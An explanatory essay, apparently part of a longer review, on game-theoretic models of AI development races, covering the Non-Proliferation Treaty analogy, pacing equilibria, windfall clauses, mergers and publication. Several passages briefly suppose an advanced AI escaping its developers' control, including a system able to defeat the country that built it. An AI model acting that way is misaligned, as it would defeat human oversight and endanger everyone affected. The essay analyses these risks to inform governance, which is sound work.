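Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons might grow enormously within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty to prevent this, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed that it should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers had to take their objections seriously because several of them were thought capable of building a bomb within ten years.

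The two governments began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. The final treaty commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. In return, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, since these countries were close enough to building a bomb to win concessions but far enough away to find the offer attractive. About forty countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

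It is harder to show that the exchange of technology caused this. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango rejects their reading of the treaty, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping members and was willing to help some non-members. American and Soviet allies also needed their own bombs less because a superpower protected them. Several studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements before helping, which gave countries a clearer reason to join.

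*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes the continuing argument about whether the policy did more harm than good. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, concedes that the system failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

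The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserves the threat of retaliation that the model relies on, because a member can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it would do so, three years before its first nuclear test. A country that gives up its bargaining power for a promise can later see that promise broken. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

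For most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, going without nuclear weapons has been a lasting but tolerable disadvantage. They kept their governments and armies, and many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. A country that is behind in AI could accept similar terms if it expected to keep as much. But no ally could protect it if the leader's AI could overcome every other country's defences.

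## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the choice to race

A side that faces no threat of retaliation may still hold back, because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that harms its own developer. In the model by Abraham and colleagues from the first section, this danger is a fixed loss. If we treat it as a probability instead, we can calculate how large the risk must be before racing is no longer worthwhile.

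### A gamble against half the prize

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1. If both hold back, each can expect ½. If only one races, it causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, which leaves both sides with 0. Otherwise, the racer gets 1 − *k* and the other side gets *k*. The winner takes everything when *k* is 0, and coming first brings no advantage when *k* is ½.

A lone racer expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*), so breaking joint restraint pays if

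*p* < 1 − 1/(2(1 − *k*)).

| What the loser keeps (*k*) | Risk above which joint restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 | 44 per cent |
| 0.2 | 38 per cent |
| 0.3 | 29 per cent |
| 0.4 | 17 per cent |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below the figure in the table and an assurance game if it is above. At a risk of 40 per cent, a lone racer expects 0.42 if the loser keeps 0.3, which is less than the ½ it gets from restraint. If the loser keeps nothing, the lone racer expects 0.6 and should race. As in the first section, making defeat worse turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

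If a second racer adds no danger, as assumed so far, racing is always the best reply to a rival that races. That can change if each racer adds its own risk. Suppose *k* is 0.3 and the risk is 40 per cent with one racer but 70 per cent with two. A side whose rival is racing expects 0.15 if it joins in and 0.18 if it stays out, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. If *k* is 0, staying out is worth nothing, so it should join in unless doing so makes catastrophe certain.

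*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) makes a similar point about two parties that each decide whether to let an AI begin improving itself. Its results follow if starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and costs both parties *r*. When the risks add up and *r* is ¾, a lone starter gains ¼ but two starters lose ½ each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 1½, neither party would start even if the other did. But if a second start adds no risk, the same *r* gives an assurance game, because a party whose rival has started already bears the cost and gains 1 by starting too. The incentive to start therefore depends on whether the main danger is that one system goes wrong or that any of several might.

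### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In these games each side chooses only once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm in their model picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the leader is above the threshold, and the danger may grow with the leader's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

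Until then, a firm with capability *a* whose rival has capability *b* earns profits at the rate e^(α*a* − β*b*), where α > β, so its own progress raises its profits more than equal progress by its rival lowers them. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Two firms that pace stay on the threshold, so their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any danger. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms rise further and further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of such a race in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk.

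The outcome then depends on two comparisons. The firms gain (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth by racing together instead of pacing, so both prefer pacing if the effective hazard is higher than that. But a firm that slows down alone while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth, which is a larger loss because the firm forgoes the benefit of its own progress and still suffers from its rival's.

With an own-gain rate (α) of 2, a rival-harm rate (β) of 1 and a safety speed of ½, the two cutoffs on the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1.

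| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

These results cover equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current capabilities and the threshold. In the middle range, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Each would prefer that both pace, but neither wants to slow down if its rival will race regardless.

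The cutoffs are rates, so they are meaningful only relative to profit growth. If racing together made profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than pacing, the firms could pace only if the annual chance of disaster from racing reached roughly 5 per cent. With the same ratio of α to β, they could also keep racing until that chance reached about 10 per cent. This is a high risk, and fast-growing firms would tolerate more. Firms in the model tolerate such risks partly because they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

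Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to pace, because a firm that stays at the threshold then gives up less growth. If the danger is the same at every distance above the threshold, raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the danger grows in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

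A sharper contest raises only the upper cutoff. Suppose the own-gain and rival-harm rates rise from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3, so that a lead is worth more but a joint race brings the same growth as before. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, and the upper one doubles to 2. The firms can agree to pace at the same level of danger as before, but they can stay trapped in a race at twice the danger.

### Why a leader may not slow down first

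An example from the middle range shows how close this decision can be. The effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2 to its rival's 0.1. If the leader slows to the safe speed of ½ while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profits stay flat, because the rival's progress cancels out the leader's. The table gives the value of each choice per unit of the leader's initial profit. The last figure follows from the same formulas.

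| The leader's choice | What happens next | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | The leader stays ahead until a disaster | 0.3448 |
| Slow down | The rival draws level, and both race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down | The rival draws level, and both pace | 0.3699 |

Against a rival that will never stop, a leader that slows down gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and does slightly worse than if it had kept racing (0.3396 against 0.3448). Against a rival that will pace once it is level, slowing down is clearly better. At this level of danger, a leader unsure which kind of rival it faces should slow down if it sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that the rival will pace.

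At lower levels of danger, however, a leader is harder to dissuade from racing than two tied firms, even though it stands to lose just as much in a disaster. Tied firms can pace once the effective hazard reaches 0.5. If the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold, a firm that is 0.1 ahead will give up its lead only at a hazard above about 0.70, and a firm that is 0.3 ahead only above about 0.90.

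The choice to race also depends on how far capability is already ahead of safety. Firms above the threshold can pause until safety catches up, but the danger continues during the pause because it comes from what they have already built. With a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms will wait at most about 0.12 units of time, in which racing together would raise their profits by 13 per cent. If safety would take longer to catch up, they race forever instead. An agreement that would have worked early in a race may therefore be impossible later, even though the danger has not fallen.

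Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the whole history of the race, which allows the grim trigger from the previous section. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to a joint race. A cheater does no better than in a joint race, because its rival sees the change of speed at once and matches it. In the earlier formula, a cheater gained for one round before its rival responded.

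### What happens when rivals cannot see internal models

Companies often use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The firm's rival sees the capability only at deployment.

A cheater can now race for the length of the lag while its rival still paces. By the time the rival finds out and starts to race, the cheater has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*. If both then race at full speed, the rival never closes that gap. The cheater earns more as long as no disaster happens, and the threat of a joint race may no longer deter cheating.

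The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained, calculated from the paper's formula for the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a danger that is constant above the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which the firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile, almost any secrecy makes pacing fail. When the danger is greater, the firms can tolerate a longer lag, because a secret lead is worth less if it is likely to end in disaster. These lags are measured in progress rather than months, so firms that could trust each other with a three-month lag today might not be able to if AI sped up AI research.

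Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators, such as METR, to follow their internal research. This would help a firm that wanted to pace but feared that a rival was secretly sprinting. Their model may understate the need for such evaluators, though, because in it a capability creates no danger until a firm deploys it. A firm that used a secret AI system for research, or lost control of it internally, could cause harm before its rivals knew the system existed.

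Whether firms stop racing depends on trust as well as on how quickly they detect that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop but cannot restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If delays tend to be long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is weak, two firms that are not of this type almost always stop.

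Better monitoring can make things worse at first. At the middle level of trust, somewhat faster detection means each firm loses little by waiting until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately, so stopping becomes worthwhile again.

### What the model leaves out of a winner-take-all race

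In the first of these models, if both firms race at full speed, the gap between their capabilities stays the same and their profits grow at the same rate. A firm that cheated during a lag of 0.6 would gain a lead of 0.3 and earn about two and a half times as much as its rival, but the rival would stay in business and its profits would keep growing. The model has no equivalent of a decisive economic or strategic advantage.

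Now suppose, in the same example, that a short sprint would freeze the rival's capability for good. The winner could then return to the safety threshold and pace alone. Its profits would grow at a rate of 1 instead of 0.5, because the rival's progress would no longer slow their growth. At a discount rate of 3, pacing alone is worth 0.5, compared with 0.4 for pacing together. The sprint is therefore worthwhile if its total risk of disaster is below 20 per cent.

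At a discount rate of 1.5, the two values are 2 and 1, and the sprint is worthwhile at any risk below 50 per cent. In the original model, patience favours pacing, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. If a firm can shut out its rival, patience also makes it more willing to sprint, because the firm gives more weight to the years after its victory. The reassuring results therefore apply to races that resemble today's competition between AI companies, and much less to a race for permanent control.

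The arrival of AGI could also change the calculation all at once. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI may arrive in any round, and that countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. With the first section's numbers for a permanent loss, a country that races alone gains 5 in expected prize and loses 3 to the added danger, so it comes out 2 ahead. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only about 0.1 more per round than racing to cancel that gain. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development needs to earn 2 more per round. Customers who prefer a careful developer might make up the difference early in the race, but probably not near the end.

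Making models more realistic does not always strengthen the case for racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that a risk of catastrophe that accumulates during the race could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would bring the kind of victory that Fudenberg and Koh leave out. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this belief for the sake of argument and try to show that it is a reason not to race.

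They argue that their opponents need two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. For that, it would have to arrive quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first, since otherwise the United States would have no race to win.

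From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers. First, a rival that understands the stakes has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals expected to win themselves. Unaware rivals would contradict the reason for racing, and hiding the project is unlikely to work. Rivals would expect to win only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Rivals might steal the technology instead of attacking, but then the United States would gain no lasting lead. If they can't steal it, they have more reason to attack.

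The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the country that built it, so failure would be as extreme as victory. Failure is also more likely when progress is fast enough to leave every rival behind, because the country has little time to develop methods of control.

The third danger arises even if the project succeeds. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases this danger because it requires speed and secrecy. Americans who race to protect liberal democracy might therefore lose it in their own country.

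These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, and a joint race gives each 1. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. However, Katzke and Futerman invented the numbers, and they assume their conclusion by valuing a lone victory so far below mutual restraint.

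The argument is strongest against somebody who expects a sudden and total victory, and weaker against somebody who expects a slower one, like the widening leads in Sytsma's RAND model. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see a gradual defeat coming and could intervene, and that gradual gains tend to spread. These points are reasonable, but they depend on what rivals would do and how fast ideas travel, so they no longer follow from the racer's own assumptions. The argument about control also has a gap, because a decisive advantage makes losing control more harmful, but a government could still believe that its engineers had made that loss very unlikely.

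### When a moratorium would serve a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a self-interested state preferred to pause. They consider two states. Each either pauses, which is perfectly safe but slower, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

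A state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table applies the formulas to two evenly matched states.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
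| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two figures in each row, the states are in an assurance game. In the first row, total defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.6 means catastrophe is clearly worse than total defeat. If the two were equally bad, *C* would be 0, and evenly matched states would race unless the risk was about 50 per cent, as in the simple gamble above. Greater uncertainty favours pausing because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race.

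A gap between the states creates a different danger, because the leader may pause while the follower races. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause even if its rival races, provided *C* is above about 1.4. The follower will join the pause only if *C* is above about 3.6, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between those values, only the follower races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a follower that races below the safety threshold does no harm. Which model is right depends on whether a follower could cause a catastrophe with a carelessly built system no more capable than the leader's.

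Roussel and colleagues call the safe choice a moratorium, but in their equations two pausing states still reach superintelligence and one of them wins. Their result therefore compares a careful race with a hurried one. A ban under which nobody built superintelligence would spare both states the risk of coming second, so it might be easier to accept. But it would have to last longer, and each state would have to trust that the other had stopped.

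They argue that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. This evidence suggests that more people fear a loss of control. But in the model a pause depends on how *C* compares with the winner's advantage, and politicians have also been talking more about the importance of winning. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

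### The case for racing to win

Supporters of racing can accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers used in it. If the risk of catastrophe is small enough, racing is the better choice in every model above. Some supporters also think losing the race would be about as bad as catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Fudenberg and Koh name Aschenbrenner, the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that a developer that slows down only lets a rival press ahead.

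*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's blunter version of the argument: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash compares the loser to a country that tries to build missiles after its enemy has already launched. On this view, an agreement would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 per cent, and even then nobody could enforce it.

The post replies that this figure depends on a hidden assumption. Suppose that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, that winning is worth *W*, and that catastrophe is a loss of *D*. If the other side holds back, building is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

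This formula doesn't include the harm from losing, because a side can't lose if its rival has stopped. Making defeat worse therefore never turns this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where restraint only slows the race and one side still loses. So fear of permanent loss is a much better argument against an agreement to slow down than against an agreement to stop before anyone finishes.

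Permanent loss still matters under the second kind of agreement, because it raises how much each side must trust the other. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 71 per cent if losing is five times as bad, and to 80 per cent if losing is as bad as catastrophe.

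Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to race. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. A 10 per cent risk is far too small to justify stopping for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be, at worst, as bad as winning would be good. To justify stopping at that risk, they would have to think a catastrophe more than nine times as bad, and human extinction could easily be that bad.

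They may also disagree about whether their own restraint would reduce the danger. In Tan's model of the "suicide region", restraint doesn't help because the rival deploys regardless. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, waiting also protects the leader, but only if the rival stops when it catches up.

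Katzke and Futerman give an example that combines these disagreements. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that puts its own survival first will build. But it should hold back if inspections could cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. It should also hold back if it decided that Chinese dominance was less than half as bad as losing control, provided that dominance was by far the likelier result of a Chinese project. A government would find it much easier to believe that dominance was less bad if it expected to recover from defeat within a few years.

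## Ways to reduce the gain from arriving first

A developer may race because it wants the prize, or because it ignores the danger its speed creates for everyone else. Shrinking the prize addresses only the first cause, so how much this helps depends on how much of the racing is due to the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to separate the two causes.

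### How much of the race is about the prize

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Each uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes each later stage less dangerous, so in Gan's main case a slower takeoff is safer.

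One commercial prize is worth half of the industry's final value. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who finish at the same time wins it 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. The advantage of finishing first is therefore much smaller than in a winner-take-all race.

Gan then asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the takeoff before a developer accepts it. With *N* developers, a racing developer requires a reduction in the total hazard of

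*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). If the three developers decided together, they would accept a month's delay if it reduced the danger by 0.25 percentage points, because a shared delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. A developer deciding alone ignores the danger to the other two, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

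The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause of racing. The takeoff length in the second row follows from the model's formula.

| What the developers respond to | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, while ignoring the danger to others | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| The prize, but counting all the danger they add | 3.1 per cent | 37 months | 33 per cent |
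| No prize for speed, while ignoring the danger to others | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| A common rule that maximises their joint value | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already count the danger to others, removing the contest closes the remaining 39 per cent. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

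These percentages depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. Gan chose the contest's sensitivity to a head start to produce that share, rather than measuring it. The second is the 75 per cent risk, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a risk of 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average over both orders is 44 per cent. With a risk below about 12 per cent, no sensitivity produces the assumed share, because developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan points out that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate covering every possible future.

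The contest is therefore the larger cause only if racing is very dangerous. In that case, even a partial reduction in the prize helps a lot. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts research from 50 to 8 per cent of computing power and the risk from 75 to 49 per cent.

### Giving away the winnings

Companies could reduce the gain from winning by promising in advance to give part of it away. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose a binding contract under which an AI company would donate part of its profits if they grew larger than any company has earned before. In their illustration, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that. A company whose profits equalled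 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Signing costs little today, because such profits are unlikely.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that the same promise could make a race safer. They add it to the 2013 race model, in which lower enmity (a smaller loss when a rival wins) leads teams to take more precautions. Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and all the firms think that a fraction *d* of its value is lost when it goes to good causes. The donated part is worth the same to a firm whoever wins, so the firms compete only for what the winner keeps. Enmity is multiplied by

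(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

The table applies this to the earlier example of a permanent loss, with two teams that know each other's capabilities, an enmity of 0.83 and a µ of 1. It assumes *d* is a quarter.

| Share of the prize given away | Enmity that remains | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10 per cent | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 50 per cent | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 90 per cent | 0.11 | 0.10 |
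| All | 0 | 0 |

A company giving away a tenth of its winnings, as in the illustration above, would barely change the race. To make the race safe, a clause would have to require the company to give away nearly all of its winnings.

Firms might agree to pledge the whole prize. In an example from Bova and colleagues with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, both firms gain from this pledge if *d* is at most about 0.4, because a safer race is worth more to them than the profits. In the more dangerous race in the table, they would gain even if donating the prize destroyed three quarters of its value. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed it, so no firm would risk being the only one bound.

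Firms can also sign after they know who is ahead, in which case they need to pledge less of the prize. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6, pledging 47 per cent is enough to make full safety its best choice. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.6 to 0.88.

Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible because firms that have signed it would rarely want to leave during the race. But it is harder to uphold after the race, when the winner gains by breaking its promise. In the last example, the winner gets 0.88 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it breaks it. By then the promise has already made the race safer, so the winner gains nothing more by honouring it. Rivals that foresee this commitment problem will not slow down.

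O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company rich enough to owe the money might find loopholes, defeat lawsuits, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These measures might work if the company's government were still stronger than the company, but no court could enforce the contract against a country that dominated all the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly predicts that a national AI project could offer only "soft" commitments to share its benefits, because binding ones are probably technically infeasible.

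The clause could also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because investors may prefer a rival that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying recipients in shares instead of cash and giving new investors first claim on the profits. The clause shares only money and leaves the winner in control of the AI, so a state that fears subordination would have almost as much reason to race as before.

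### Guaranteeing the loser a share

Some benefits could go directly to the loser instead of to good causes. In the earlier example of Tan's "suicide region", where a country deploys AGI only to avoid coming second, the follower got nothing. The table keeps the same numbers (a deployment cost of 10, an 80 per cent chance that the AGI is safe and a loss of 100 for each country in a catastrophe) but gives the follower a share of the AGI's value, *V*.

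| Follower's share | Leading beats following if *V* is above | Deploying beats having no AGI if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 per cent | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| 25 per cent | 25 | 50 |
| 40 per cent | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The suicide region is the range between the last two columns. Giving the follower a share of 10 or even 25 per cent moves this range upwards without narrowing it, and the range disappears only when the share is 40 per cent. A country then prefers to lead only if the benefit of deployment exceeds the combined harm to both countries. The worse a catastrophe would be, the larger the share needed to remove the range, and this share approaches an equal split.

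A country that has just won an overwhelming advantage would give up a great deal by handing over 40 per cent of its value, so the follower has little reason to expect it to do so. The technology-sharing bargain described earlier avoids part of this problem, because the leader shares its discoveries during the race. A follower may also have a share that doesn't depend on a promise, such as the independence its nuclear weapons protect.

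Tan also proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Raising the leader's threshold from 12.5 to 62.5 would require a deposit of 200, twice the loss one country would suffer in a catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. A deposit of 20 would raise the threshold only to 17.5. A deposit that size might still discourage a company from taking risks that fall well short of catastrophe, but rival states have no authority above them to hold the money.

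### Mergers and joint projects

If competitors merge into one organisation, they no longer have rivals to beat. In Gan's model, a single developer behaves exactly as three do under a common rule. Increasing the number of developers from two to four raises the share of computing power used for research from 11 per cent to 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk of catastrophe from 53 per cent to 81 per cent.

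Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, more competitors can make each developer slower. Even then, total risk rises with every added developer in Gan's calculations, which go up to five.

An earlier finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous, supports the same conclusion. However, they divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether this also makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe depends on the number of firms, and the effect reverses at the point where firms begin to expect AGI to leave them worse off.

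Limiting computing power can backfire. *New research finds competition can make race to artificial general intelligence less safe*, a university summary of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on capability. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the research, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She and her coauthors also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

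*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy too late as well as too early. A firm may wait too long because it can learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. A merged company would have no rivals to wait for. The paper finds premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as today's leading language models may well be.

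*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for joint international projects, including a "Multinational AGI Consortium" and a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory". It suggests offering AI technology and resources to countries without leading developers to give them a reason to join. Rendall and colleagues discuss an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. An AI leader and its rivals could similarly disagree about who should hand over their research first.

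A joint project also concentrates power. A merger of the leading companies would remove the competitors that now limit what any one of them can do, and an international monopoly would have no outside rival at all. Whoever controlled the project could have the kind of advantage that the competitors were racing for. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup therefore applies to joint projects too, even if they are slower and safer than competing ones. Keeping two rivals would preserve some check on each, but in Gan's model most of the danger would remain.

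### Publishing every discovery

Developers could remove the contest without merging by publishing everything they learn about making AI more capable. In Gan's ideal case, every finding reaches all developers at once, so nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research then speeds up the whole industry and adds to one shared danger in the same proportion. Each developer therefore has the same reason to slow down as the whole industry, and research falls to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would set. Removing the contest while developers keep separate technologies would leave research at 0.33 per cent.

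Publication helps followers catch up, which is a common worry about openness, but this result shows that it also keeps a developer from gaining a lead by doing more research. To have this effect, publication must be nearly complete and immediate. A developer that could publish six months late could build up a six-month head start, which would multiply its odds against each rival by about 1.6. It would then have a reason to speed up the research it could keep private. Each developer would like the others to publish while it kept its own best ideas, so someone would have to enforce the rule.

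Foreign rivals are a harder problem because if American developers published everything, Chinese developers could use it without publishing anything in return. Gan leaves this problem out of the model and notes that publication limited to domestic companies would need some way to keep foreigners from getting access.

Complete openness would also give dangerous knowledge to people outside the race. Gan's model counts only failures and loss of control at the developers themselves, so it leaves out the risk that someone uses published methods to attack power grids or design a pathogen. To slow a race without these side effects, developers would have to share their findings with all serious competitors, including foreign ones, and nobody else, which would be close to a joint project.

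### One developer's restraint and a common limit

A company that worries about the race could slow down. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should respond to a convincing commitment to slow down by doing the same, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds a much weaker response. The table compares the effects of one of the three developers limiting its research with those of all three adopting the same limit.

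| Limit on research | Research by the two unrestrained rivals | Risk if one developer keeps the limit | Risk if all three keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 46 per cent | 68 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 44 per cent | 65 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 0.06 per cent | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 6 per cent |

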